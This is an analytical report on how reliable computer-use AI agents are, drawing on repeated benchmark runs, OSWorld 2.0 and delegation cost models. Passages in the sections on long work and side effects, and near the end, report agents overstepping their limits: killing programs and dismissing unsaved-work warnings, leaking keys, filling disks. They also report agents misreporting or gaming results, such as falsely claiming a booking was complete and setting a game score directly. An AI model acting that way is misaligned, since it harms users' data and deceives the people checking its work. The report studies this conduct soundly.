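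In other cases, the instructions were ambiguous. When asked to make Times New Roman "the default font", GPT-5 changed it for the open document, but the script checked the program's settings. When asked to add a "note" to a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the script checked for speaker notes. A careful assistant would probably ask what the user meant.

The researchers simulated such a user with a language model that had been given the script's requirements. After a failed attempt, the model told the agent what was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. This produced the best all-three rates for Claude and Kimi. Telling the agents only that they had failed also helped, and it helped Kimi much more than clarifying the instructions in advance. Both kinds of feedback require someone to notice the failure.

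The feedback sometimes revealed too much. When asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude turned off the dimming setting, but the script checked the inactivity timeout setting instead. The simulated user then gave Claude the exact name and value that the script required, although a real user would have had no reason to complain.

### Learning from earlier attempts

The last remedy was to compare an agent's successful and failed runs at a task and write a plan for its next attempts. After two rounds, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three runs had risen by 7.5 points, and its average success rate by 4.4. Unlike clearer instructions, the plans mainly helped GPT-5 succeed more consistently at tasks it could already complete.

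Claude got worse after the first round and had only partly recovered after the second. The researchers suspect the cause was Claude's preference for solving tasks with code, because the system that compared the runs relied on changes on the screen and could miss what the code had done. The method also used the true scores of the earlier runs and applied each plan to the same task it came from, so it models routine work better than new requests.

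Learning from experience can even make an agent's results vary more between runs. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers agents that save lessons as they work through WebArena's web tasks. In five of six task areas, one such memory system using GPT-5-mini had a larger spread between runs than an agent without memory, though the effect depended on the model.

### When the same score hides different successes

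Guan and colleagues repeated part of ComponentBench, their benchmark of very short web tasks, to see how stable its scores were. They ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks, each in two modes. In one mode the agent had only screenshots and screen coordinates, and in the other it could also use the page's underlying structure.

GPT-5 mini, using only screenshots, completed 146 tasks (52.5%) in each of two runs, but only 122 of them were the same. Another 24 tasks succeeded only in the first run and 24 only in the second, so 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome.

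In the other seven combinations of model and mode, the share of tasks whose result changed was smaller, ranging from 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash with access to the page structure to 13.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without it. No overall score moved by more than 1.4 points. The changes were concentrated in medium and hard tasks, especially those involving dragging and sliders.

A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of a consistent agent, and even the overall score isn't always stable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software repairs, in which the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Variation of that size could hide a lead like GPT-5.4's 2.6 points over people on OSWorld.

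### Late-2026 models

The newest repeated runs look much better. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It completed 42 tasks all five times, two tasks four times and six tasks never. Its average success rate was 87.2%, its pass@5 (the share of tasks completed at least once) was 88%, and its pass^5 (the share completed all five times) was 84%.

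In the April study, GPT-5 scored 45% for three attempts and 36% for ten, so its pass^5 must have been roughly between the two. Astra's 84% is based on a small sample of 50 tasks and has a 95% interval of about 71% to 92%, but even 71% is far above GPT-5's result.

An agent can succeed repeatedly on the same task while using different methods. Astra's five successful runs of a spreadsheet task that involved cleaning up film titles took between two and seven batches of actions. In the shortest run it entered one formula for the whole column, and in the longest it worked through successive rows.

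Some of the improvement over GPT-5 may come from differences in the test. Aggarwal and colleagues used a different harness and left out tasks that depend on the internet, which removes one source of variation. When they shortened the delay between an action and the next screenshot from a few seconds to a few hundredths of a second, the number of tasks Astra completed all five times fell from 42 to 40. A screenshot taken too soon can miss a dialog box that hasn't opened yet.

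Faulty tasks or scripts may explain some of the six tasks that Astra never completed. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reached a top score of exactly 91.6% on this set, with partial credit included, which suggests that such faults limit the maximum score. The models could also share a weakness.

An agent that completes nearly every task can't be very inconsistent, so harder tasks would test consistency better. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra's partial score at the same setting was 68.2%. If every step is equally reliable, completing a task five times in a row is as hard as completing one task five times as long. An agent that rarely fails six-step tasks could still be quite inconsistent on tasks with hundreds of steps.

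Other researchers have run recent models several times but published only averages. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) averages each task's results over three runs of GPT-5.4 in each of five configurations and over two runs of Claude Opus 5.5. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed an average of 79.7% of OSWorld tasks over three runs with one of the planning methods. Given that average, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs could be anywhere from 39% to 80%. The existing runs would be enough to count the tasks that succeeded every time.

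### A wider set of reliability measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that consistency is only one part of reliability. They took ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
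| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use similar kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Success when data formats or tool names change, relative to normal |
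| | Wording | Success with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated 80% likely to have succeeded did so 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures |
| | Brier score | The squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
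| | Severity | How harmful the violations are |

They define outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 when all its runs have the same result and 0 when half of them succeed. In the earlier example, Agent A would score 0.16 and Agent B would score 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is of little use without the success rate.

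The measure also scores agents too high on average when there are few runs per task, because results from a small sample are often more one-sided than the agent's true odds of success. With the study's five runs per task, Agent A would average about 0.33, twice its true score. Pass^k, estimated from counts as above, doesn't have this bias.

The overall reliability score is an average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Under their draft standard, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement cannot be approved, however well it performs on average.

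Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

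Newer models' confidence estimates matched their overall accuracy more closely, but were not always better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool errors and changed data formats well, but some still had trouble with paraphrased instructions.

These results are less encouraging than Astra's, but they come from older models, and neither benchmark involves operating desktop software. The changes to the environment were also milder than WorldGUI's. Applying the same robustness ratio to WorldGUI's altered starts gives 0.61 for the best agent and 0.91 for people.

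### How consistent are people?

Nobody knows how consistently people succeed on these benchmarks. WorldGUI's published human figures appear to come from a single attempt at each task, so they can't show whether a student who completed a task once would do so again. OSWorld's human score has the same limitation.

It is therefore unfair to compare an agent's pass^10 with a human success rate from one attempt. People make careless mistakes on tasks they know how to do. Suppose the students could do 74% of OSWorld's tasks and slipped on 2% of their attempts at those. They would score about 72% on one attempt, close to their actual result, but their pass^10 would be about 60%. If they slipped on 5% of attempts and had the same one-attempt score, their pass^10 would be about 46%. GPT-5's 36% would be lower in both cases, but the gap would be much smaller than the gap between 36% and 72%.

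Repeat success is difficult to measure in people because, unlike most agents, they remember their earlier attempts. Waiting a few weeks between attempts would reduce the effect of memory. Testing different people on the same task would instead measure how much people differ from one another.

ComponentBench's recordings may be the most useful existing data, since its three testers each attempted the same 278 tasks twice. Counting how often both of a tester's attempts at a task succeeded would give a human pass^2, though only for tasks of a few clicks, and practice would raise it slightly.

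### The all-variants rate

Repeating a task from one starting state measures consistency but not robustness. WorldGUI's structure makes a stricter measure possible, because each of its 111 goals has an ordinary start and several altered ones. The all-variants rate would be the share of goals that an agent achieves from every starting state:

all-variants rate = goals achieved from every start ÷ all goals

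An agent might merge the correct cells when it starts from the ordinary worksheet and when it starts with A1 to K1 selected, but merge the wrong row when it starts with A2 to K2 selected. It would get no credit for that goal, but would get credit for two of the three tasks under the ordinary success rate.

The published totals allow a very wide range for the share of goals completed from every altered start. If each goal has four or five such starts, the best agent's 205 successes on them could mean that it completed anywhere from none to 51 of the goals (46%) from every start. For people, the range is 19% to 85%. If success from one start were independent of success from the others, the rates would be about 1% for the agent and 42% for people. The true rates are probably higher, because attempts at variants of the same goal tend to succeed or fail together.

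Zhao and colleagues could calculate both rates from their existing records of individual runs. Those records are enough for the human rate because one student attempted every version of each goal.

A single run from each starting state would still not separate inconsistency from sensitivity to the starting state. An agent with a 90% chance of success from every start would succeed from all six only 53% of the time (0.9^6), even though the starting state made no difference. Running the task six times from the ordinary start would measure pass^6, the chance that all six runs succeed. If pass^6 is also about 53%, the agent has a consistency problem. If its rate of success from all six different starts is clearly lower than its pass^6, the altered starts are causing extra failures.

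*OpenApps* (2025) similarly separates how much agents' success varies within one version of an app from how much it varies across versions with different content or appearance. Seven agents completed more than 10,000 runs. Success sometimes differed considerably between versions, so testing only one version would have made some agents look more dependable than they were.

Running each WorldGUI task five times would require 3,055 runs. If each run took about 90 seconds and cost $0.53, Astra's averages per task on OSWorld, the total would be roughly 76 hours of running time and $1,600. Judging the results would take more work, since people have to decide whether each WorldGUI run succeeded. For each goal, researchers could then multiply an agent's success rates from the different starting points, and average these products over all goals.

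The all-variants rate falls as annotators add variants, so it can be compared across benchmarks only if they use the same number of variants per goal. It is also sensitive to errors, because one broken variant makes the whole goal unachievable. If 2% of WorldGUI's tasks were broken at random, about a tenth of its goals would contain a broken task. The rate cannot be trusted until someone checks the 90 tasks that people failed.

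Writing more variants by hand may not be necessary. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a language model proposes altered starting states for existing tasks, such as a closed document, a dialog box in the way or an output file that already holds old values. An agent sets them up, and a validator rejects any that change the goal. The paper uses these variants to train agents, but the same method could give every goal in a benchmark an equal number of starting states.

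## When a success rate is enough to rely on an agent

An agent that fails half the time can be worth using if a person can spot each failure at a glance. An agent that almost never fails can be a bad choice if one mistake sends money to the wrong account. So whether an agent is ready depends on the job, and the case for handing over a particular job goes something like this:

1. The benchmark's tasks resemble the job.
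2. The agent succeeds over the job's full length, not just on parts of it.
3. Someone notices when the agent fails.
4. Failures are cheap to undo.
5. Delegating saves time or money once checking and repairs are counted.
6. So the agent is ready for this job.

A success rate is evidence about whether an agent can do the work. It doesn't measure how easily the work can be checked or undone, or the costs involved, so the person delegating has to assess those separately. They also have to consider how closely the test resembles the job. A high score on OSWorld's short tasks is useful to someone who wants spreadsheet cells filled in, but it's weak evidence that the agent can file a monthly expense claim on a company's own portal.

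### When delegating saves time

Suppose a job takes a person h minutes. If an agent does it, the person spends c minutes checking the result. If the result is wrong, the person spends r minutes undoing the damage and then h minutes doing the job from scratch. With a success rate of p, the person's average time is:

c + (1 − p)(h + r)

Delegating saves time when this is less than h, which happens when:

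p > (c + r) ÷ (h + r)

For a ten-minute job that takes three minutes to check and two to undo, the threshold is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. WorldGUI's best agent, at 45.8%, is just above that. Using it would take the person 9.5 minutes on average, saving half a minute. An agent that succeeded 86% of the time would cut the average to 4.7 minutes.

The human success rate doesn't appear in this rule. An agent can be 40 points behind people and still save time, or ahead of them and save none. (The rule assumes that the person always gets the job right, which makes delegation look slightly worse than it is.)

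The success rate needed to rely on an agent varies a great deal with the job. The times below are invented, except for the 96 minutes, the median human time for an OSWorld 2.0 task.

| Job | h | c | r | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute change to a document | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Ten-minute job, quick to check | 10 | 3 | 2 | 42% |
| Ten-minute job, slow to check | 10 | 8 | 2 | 83% |
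| Ten-minute job, four hours to undo | 10 | 3 | 240 | 97% |
| Long workflow, quick to check | 96 | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Long workflow, slow to check | 96 | 45 | 10 | 52% |

Long jobs can have low thresholds because each success saves so much time. Delegating very short jobs is harder to justify. The median OSWorld task took a person about two minutes, so even an agent that outperforms people at such tasks saves no time if writing the request and checking the result also take two minutes. It still helps someone who doesn't know how to do the task, since h is much larger for them.

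The rule also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, but often the person can repair it instead of starting over. If a workflow takes a person 96 minutes and checking the agent's attempt takes 15, delegating saves time whenever the repair takes less than 81 minutes, even if the agent never finishes a task on its own. This is the best argument for paying attention to partial scores. But partial scores measure how many checkpoints the agent passed rather than how much time it saved, and the part left undone may be the slowest.

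### Errors that go unnoticed or can't be undone

All of these thresholds depend on the person catching every failure. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) shows how easily a check can miss one. The task was to book vaccinations for a patient named Jeniffer, using a scanned record and a list of requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typed "Jennifer" four times, the booking site accepted it, and the confirmation page showed a successful booking. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly judged the hepatitis B course complete, skipped that booking, and wrote in its summary that everything was booked. Simular sells a competing agent, Sai, and presumably chose a task on which Sai did well. Still, a person who only glanced at the confirmation page or the summary would have missed both mistakes.

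Suppose the check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure adds L minutes of work later. For the ten-minute job, an agent with an 86% success rate leaves an unnoticed error in 1.4% of jobs, so delegating saves time unless L is more than about six and a half hours. With a 45.8% success rate, unnoticed errors occur in 5.4% of jobs, and delegating stops saving time once L exceeds 21 minutes.

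So a more accurate agent can be worth using even when its mistakes take longer to fix, but only up to a point. If a misspelt name makes a patient lose an appointment, sorting it out might take an hour. A missed tax deadline or a leaked password could take days. For the 86% agent, skipping the check would even save time on average if a missed error took less than about 36 minutes to fix, because checking every task for three minutes would take longer overall than fixing the occasional mistake.

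Irreversible failures raise the success rate an agent needs, even when someone notices them immediately. As the time to recover from a failure (r) grows, the threshold approaches 100%. Occasional serious failures are enough to raise it substantially. If nine failures in ten take two minutes to undo and the tenth takes four hours, the average is 25.8 minutes, and the success rate needed for the ten-minute job rises from 42% to 80%. The obvious remedy is for the agent to prepare the payment or email and leave the final click to a person.

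### Testing work that takes more than an hour

Most benchmarks consist of short tasks, so they can't show whether an agent would also succeed at long jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* is the most serious attempt to test this. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original OSWorld's tasks, and almost 70% take over an hour. Nearly two thirds of the workflows need at least two programs or online services.

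One workflow is filing an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, and take the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before submitting.

In ten of the tasks, messages that arrive midway change the requirements. In one, a manager posts spending rules in a team chat and the agent fills in a purchase form. Later messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and replace the approved supplier. An agent that read the chat only once would follow outdated rules and fill in the form incorrectly.

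Six tasks require the agent to ask the user a question. A language model plays the user and answers using only a few facts about the task. In one case the agent is applying for a student visa document, and the bank certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. A careful assistant would stop and ask for a new certificate, but weaker agents submitted the application anyway.

The researchers built 31 websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank, to keep the tests repeatable. They also made the tests more realistic by keeping names, dates and amounts consistent across each user's files. But trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation, and only a few came from interviews with practitioners. Research, education and creative work make up over 40% of the benchmark, so it is probably a better guide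 to how an agent would perform in a university office than in a hospital or a warehouse.

### Results in June 2026

The best agent's completion rate of 20.6% and partial score of 54.8% are averages over tasks of very different lengths, and success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the breakdown by length completed more than 10% of tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. This is about what you'd expect if errors accumulate. The average completion rate therefore overstates how often an agent will finish an afternoon's work and understates how often it will finish a half-hour job.

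For short tasks, though, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for an agent, so it would be a mistake to choose which jobs to delegate on that basis. Among tasks that take a person under half an hour, agents had an average partial score above 70% on only 11% and below 30% on 44%. These percentages are rough because, judging by their values, there were probably only nine or 18 such tasks. A person can see immediately that a video edit looks wrong, while an agent working from occasional screenshots may not notice.

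More steps helped some agents but not others. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps and 13.9% with a limit of 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% with either limit, so its failures had causes other than too few steps.

### How agents fail on long work

The agents could mostly click buttons and write code. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, they failed in five main ways:

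- They missed information, such as a required file format in the request or a new message in the chat, or carried on without something they should have asked for.
- They acted too late on a screen that had already changed.
- They lacked knowledge of the field. One agent rebuilt a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, and the result looked right but had the wrong dimensions.
- They didn't check the result, or noticed a problem and submitted the work regardless.
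- They forgot details from early in the task by the time they needed them.

Unchecked results are the most worrying of these for someone deciding whether to delegate, because a form that looks finished but has a wrong field takes much longer to check than an obvious failure. The agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing mistakes.

Two models can also fail the same task in different ways. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's interface and left the spreadsheet's structure intact, but it missed one colleague's approval. The overwritten row would be easy to spot but might be hard to restore, while the missing approval would be easy to add once somebody noticed the omission.

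Separating the work from the checking seems to help. *LongHorizon-Harness* has one model set a small subtask, a second carry it out, and a third check the result. The third can inspect the machine but not change it, and it doesn't see the second model's reasoning, so it is less likely to accept a false claim of success. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this setup completed nine of OSWorld 2.0's tasks (8.3%), compared with three (2.8%) in the benchmark team's own run. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate rose from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of the tasks.

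Some of the improvement may come from other features of the set-up, which also breaks the job into pieces and can switch between the screen and text commands. Still, a good automatic auditor raises p by giving the agent a chance to correct itself, and it can lower c by showing the person where to look.

### Damage outside the task

An agent can complete a task and still do harm. *OSWorld 2.0* includes eight checks for such side effects and applies them to some of its tasks. They cover leaked passwords or keys, a nearly full disk, damaged documents, leftover background processes, and several changes that weaken the computer's security, such as giving a user extra permissions.

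In one run, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but published a secret access key with it. In another, the agent saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files, and left no free space. The benchmark reports these problems separately from the score, so a completion rate of 20.6% could include some tasks whose results would make a user very unhappy.

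The researchers also checked all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for attempts to get around obstacles. In about 14% of runs the agent read hidden data from the browser or a program, and in about 33% it bypassed the visible interface, for example by killing a program or changing system settings. One agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and dismissed its warnings about recovering documents. This is harmless on a test machine, but on a real one those documents could contain someone's unsaved work.

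Newer models appear to be more careful. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, includes results from a computer-use safety test with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI wrote the test and trained the best-scoring model, so the comparison between companies deserves some scepticism. The fall from 22.0% to 2.4% between two of its own models is more convincing. These rates don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use, where tasks aren't chosen to cause trouble.

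### Why there is no human gap on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* reports human completion times, not human success rates, so subtracting 20.6% from 100% doesn't give the gap between agents and people. Two annotators worked through each task to estimate how long it takes a skilled person and to confirm that it was possible. The team then revised or removed infeasible or ambiguous tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks can be done, and a much better check than most benchmarks have, but it doesn't show how often a person who had never seen a task would meet every checkpoint on the first attempt.

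The human success rate on long tasks could be well below 100%. If a careful person got each of a typical task's 27 checkpoints right 98% of the time, and slips were independent, they would complete only 58% of the tasks. At 99% per checkpoint, they would complete 76%. Without a proper human test, we can't tell whether an agent that completed 60% of the tasks would be ahead of people or far behind.

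### Scores since June

In July, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *Import AI 464* that scores on the new benchmark would climb as they had on the old one, where the best models went from about 30% to about 75% in a year. Claude Opus 5 has since completed 44.3% of the new benchmark's tasks, more than twice the June record.

Epoch AI charts agents' progress by task completion, while Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) and Steel.dev rank agents by partial score, so their figures can't be compared directly. The table gives both measures where they exist.

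| Agent | Completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark team's run, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
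| Gemini 4 Argon | Not published | 69.2% | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |

The 62.6% that OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol and the 73% that Simular reported for Sai are both partial scores. Simular's announcement calls the 73% a "success rate" in the text and labels it a partial score only on the chart. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, wrote that Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention, but it completed only 28%. An employer who relied on the 73% would expect to step in on 27% of tasks and would have to step in on 72%.

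Sai has a higher partial score than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but its task completion rate is 11 percentage points lower. Sai evidently gets most of the way through many workflows, which is useful if a person will finish them but much less useful otherwise.

Even the completion rates are hard to compare. The leaderboard has another entry for Claude Opus 5 with the same settings, with a completion rate of 31.4% and a partial score of 68.3%. Steel.dev warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, which may explain the difference. The 44.3% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97, so perhaps 11 tasks went unscored. If Opus 5 had failed all 11, its completion rate would be about 40%.

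Anthropic's changes to the test seem to have raised scores. Anthropic had earlier reported 70.6% for Opus 5, but the model had a partial score of 75.4% in the comparison with Fable 5.1, according to the website Tabbit's summary of Anthropic's release table. Several points of Fable 5.1's 77.9% may therefore come from the altered set-up.

The strongest current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, don't appear on any of these leaderboards. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, they completed 47.5% and 46.9% of tasks, respectively. These results roughly indicate how well the models handle long work, but they are little evidence of how well the models operate programs through the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* found that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam used graphical software as the main tool.

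The newer scores are also not broken down by task length, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 can now complete three-hour tasks or has only become much better at one-hour ones.

### Speed

For a long time, agents were too slow to be practical, whatever their success rate. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that should take a person less than 30 seconds.

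When Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, was timed on 37 OSWorld tasks, planning each step and reflecting on the last one took between 75% and 94% of the time, depending on the program. Clicking, typing and taking screenshots took almost none. The agent sent the model its entire history at every step, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

Two graduate students then worked out the shortest sensible sequence of actions for all 369 tasks and checked each one by carrying it out. This allowed the researchers to weight each success by its efficiency:

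weighted score = average over tasks of success × (human steps ÷ agent steps)

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, but the weighted score reduces the credit for extra steps, so an agent that completes a five-step task in ten steps earns half a point. Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 had a success rate of 41.4% and a weighted score of 28.2%. A person can click a box, type and press Enter without looking at the screen again. When the human sequences counted groups of actions like this as one step, the agent's weighted score dropped to 17.4%. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

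These results are from June 2025 and no longer describe the best agents. Many harnesses now let the model send several actions at once, as Abhyankar and colleagues suggested. In the June 2026 tests on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 482 actions per task in 103 rounds of looking and acting. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the benchmark's offline portion, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median human time per task on the full benchmark is about 96 minutes, so Astra probably stops sooner than a person would, though often without completing the task. This comparison is rough because Astra's time is an average based on simulated delays, while the human time is a median.

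The delegation rule leaves out the agent's running time. This is reasonable when the person can do something else while the agent works, but less so when the job has to be done before a meeting or the agent keeps stopping to ask questions.

### Cost

An agent's fee can be added to the rule by converting it into minutes of the person's pay:

p > (c + r + fee ÷ pay per minute) ÷ (h + r)

In June, running Claude Opus 4.8 on an OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $72 on average. With the quick-to-check workflow from the table above and a person who costs $60 an hour, an agent would need a 92% success rate. Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 20.6%. Fees came to about $350 per completed task, so a person would have been far cheaper.

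Sai's runs cost $15.70, according to Steel.dev, which lowers the threshold to 38%. Sai's completion rate of 28% is not far below that. Simular puts Sai's cost at less than two thirds of Opus 5's, so an Opus 5 run must cost at least about $23.50. At that price the threshold would be about 46%, close to the 44.3% that Opus 5 achieved. These figures are rough because they combine a median time with average fees, and the run that scored 44.3% may have cost more. Still, the best agents have gone from far from economic on this kind of work to near break-even in a few months. Opus 5 might already save money where a person's time costs $100 an hour.

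Higher scores have also tended to require disproportionately more tokens. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks using 37,000 output tokens per task, while Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% using 224,000. Their partial scores differed less, by only about five points, so someone who intends to finish the work by hand might sensibly choose the model that uses fewer tokens.

Repetition could lower the cost further. Simular says Sai saves its solution to a new task as code and replays it the next time, so the hundredth invoice costs less than the first. This design is sensible for routine work and might also make results more consistent. But the announcement doesn't include a success rate for the replays, and saved code may break when a website changes. Simular acknowledges that its agent hasn't reached human-level speed, cost or reliability.

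### Is computer use solved?

Furze (2026) argues in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that the problem is solved "for the most part". Furze, a consultant who writes about AI in education, bases this on personal experience. Furze regularly has agents manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration, and had them help with the article. Furze made this judgment in September, after the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

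Two months earlier, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) took the opposite view. It describes agents as unreliable, slow and expensive, and concludes that it's easier to do the work yourself. Its main statistic, 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, was the best available in July and is now out of date. Steelman Labs also has a commercial reason to find fault with the usual approach, because it is developing a different kind of agent in which a separate fast model handles the mouse and keyboard.

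Steelman Labs claims that agents mostly avoid the interface. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the booking form sends its data, and sent the reservation there directly. In a browser game task, Claude Opus 4.7 set the score directly. Steelman Labs thinks agents do this because they are bad at clicking, and it cites WebGames, a test of simple web tasks on which people succeed over 95% of the time and models do much worse.

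The *OSWorld 2.0* data support this for some models. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct requests to websites in 78% of its runs. Opus 4.7 did so in 37% of its runs, and relied mainly on the screen in about the same share. Whether the method matters depends on the job. A user who wants a hotel room probably doesn't mind how the agent booked it, as long as it didn't skip a warning about cancellation fees. The game is different because the agent faked the result. The benchmark's original script accepted the fake score, but the current one rejects it.

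Steelman Labs has weaker support for its claim that larger models and more computing are a dead end. Claude Opus 5, a general model of the usual kind, doubled the completion rate within months.

Furze and Steelman Labs are mostly talking about different jobs. Furze gives agents familiar work, sees the results soon afterwards, and can easily restore a web page. When work is this easy to check and undo, an agent can be well worth using even if it fails fairly often. Steelman Labs judges agents by whether they can finish more than an hour of work unsupervised, and they still fail at that more often than not. Furze's experience is evidence that current agents are useful, and it includes models too new for the July article to cover. But Furze is one satisfied user who doesn't count the failures, so this experience can't show how often they happen. Failures that looked like successes would also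 be hard for Furze to count.
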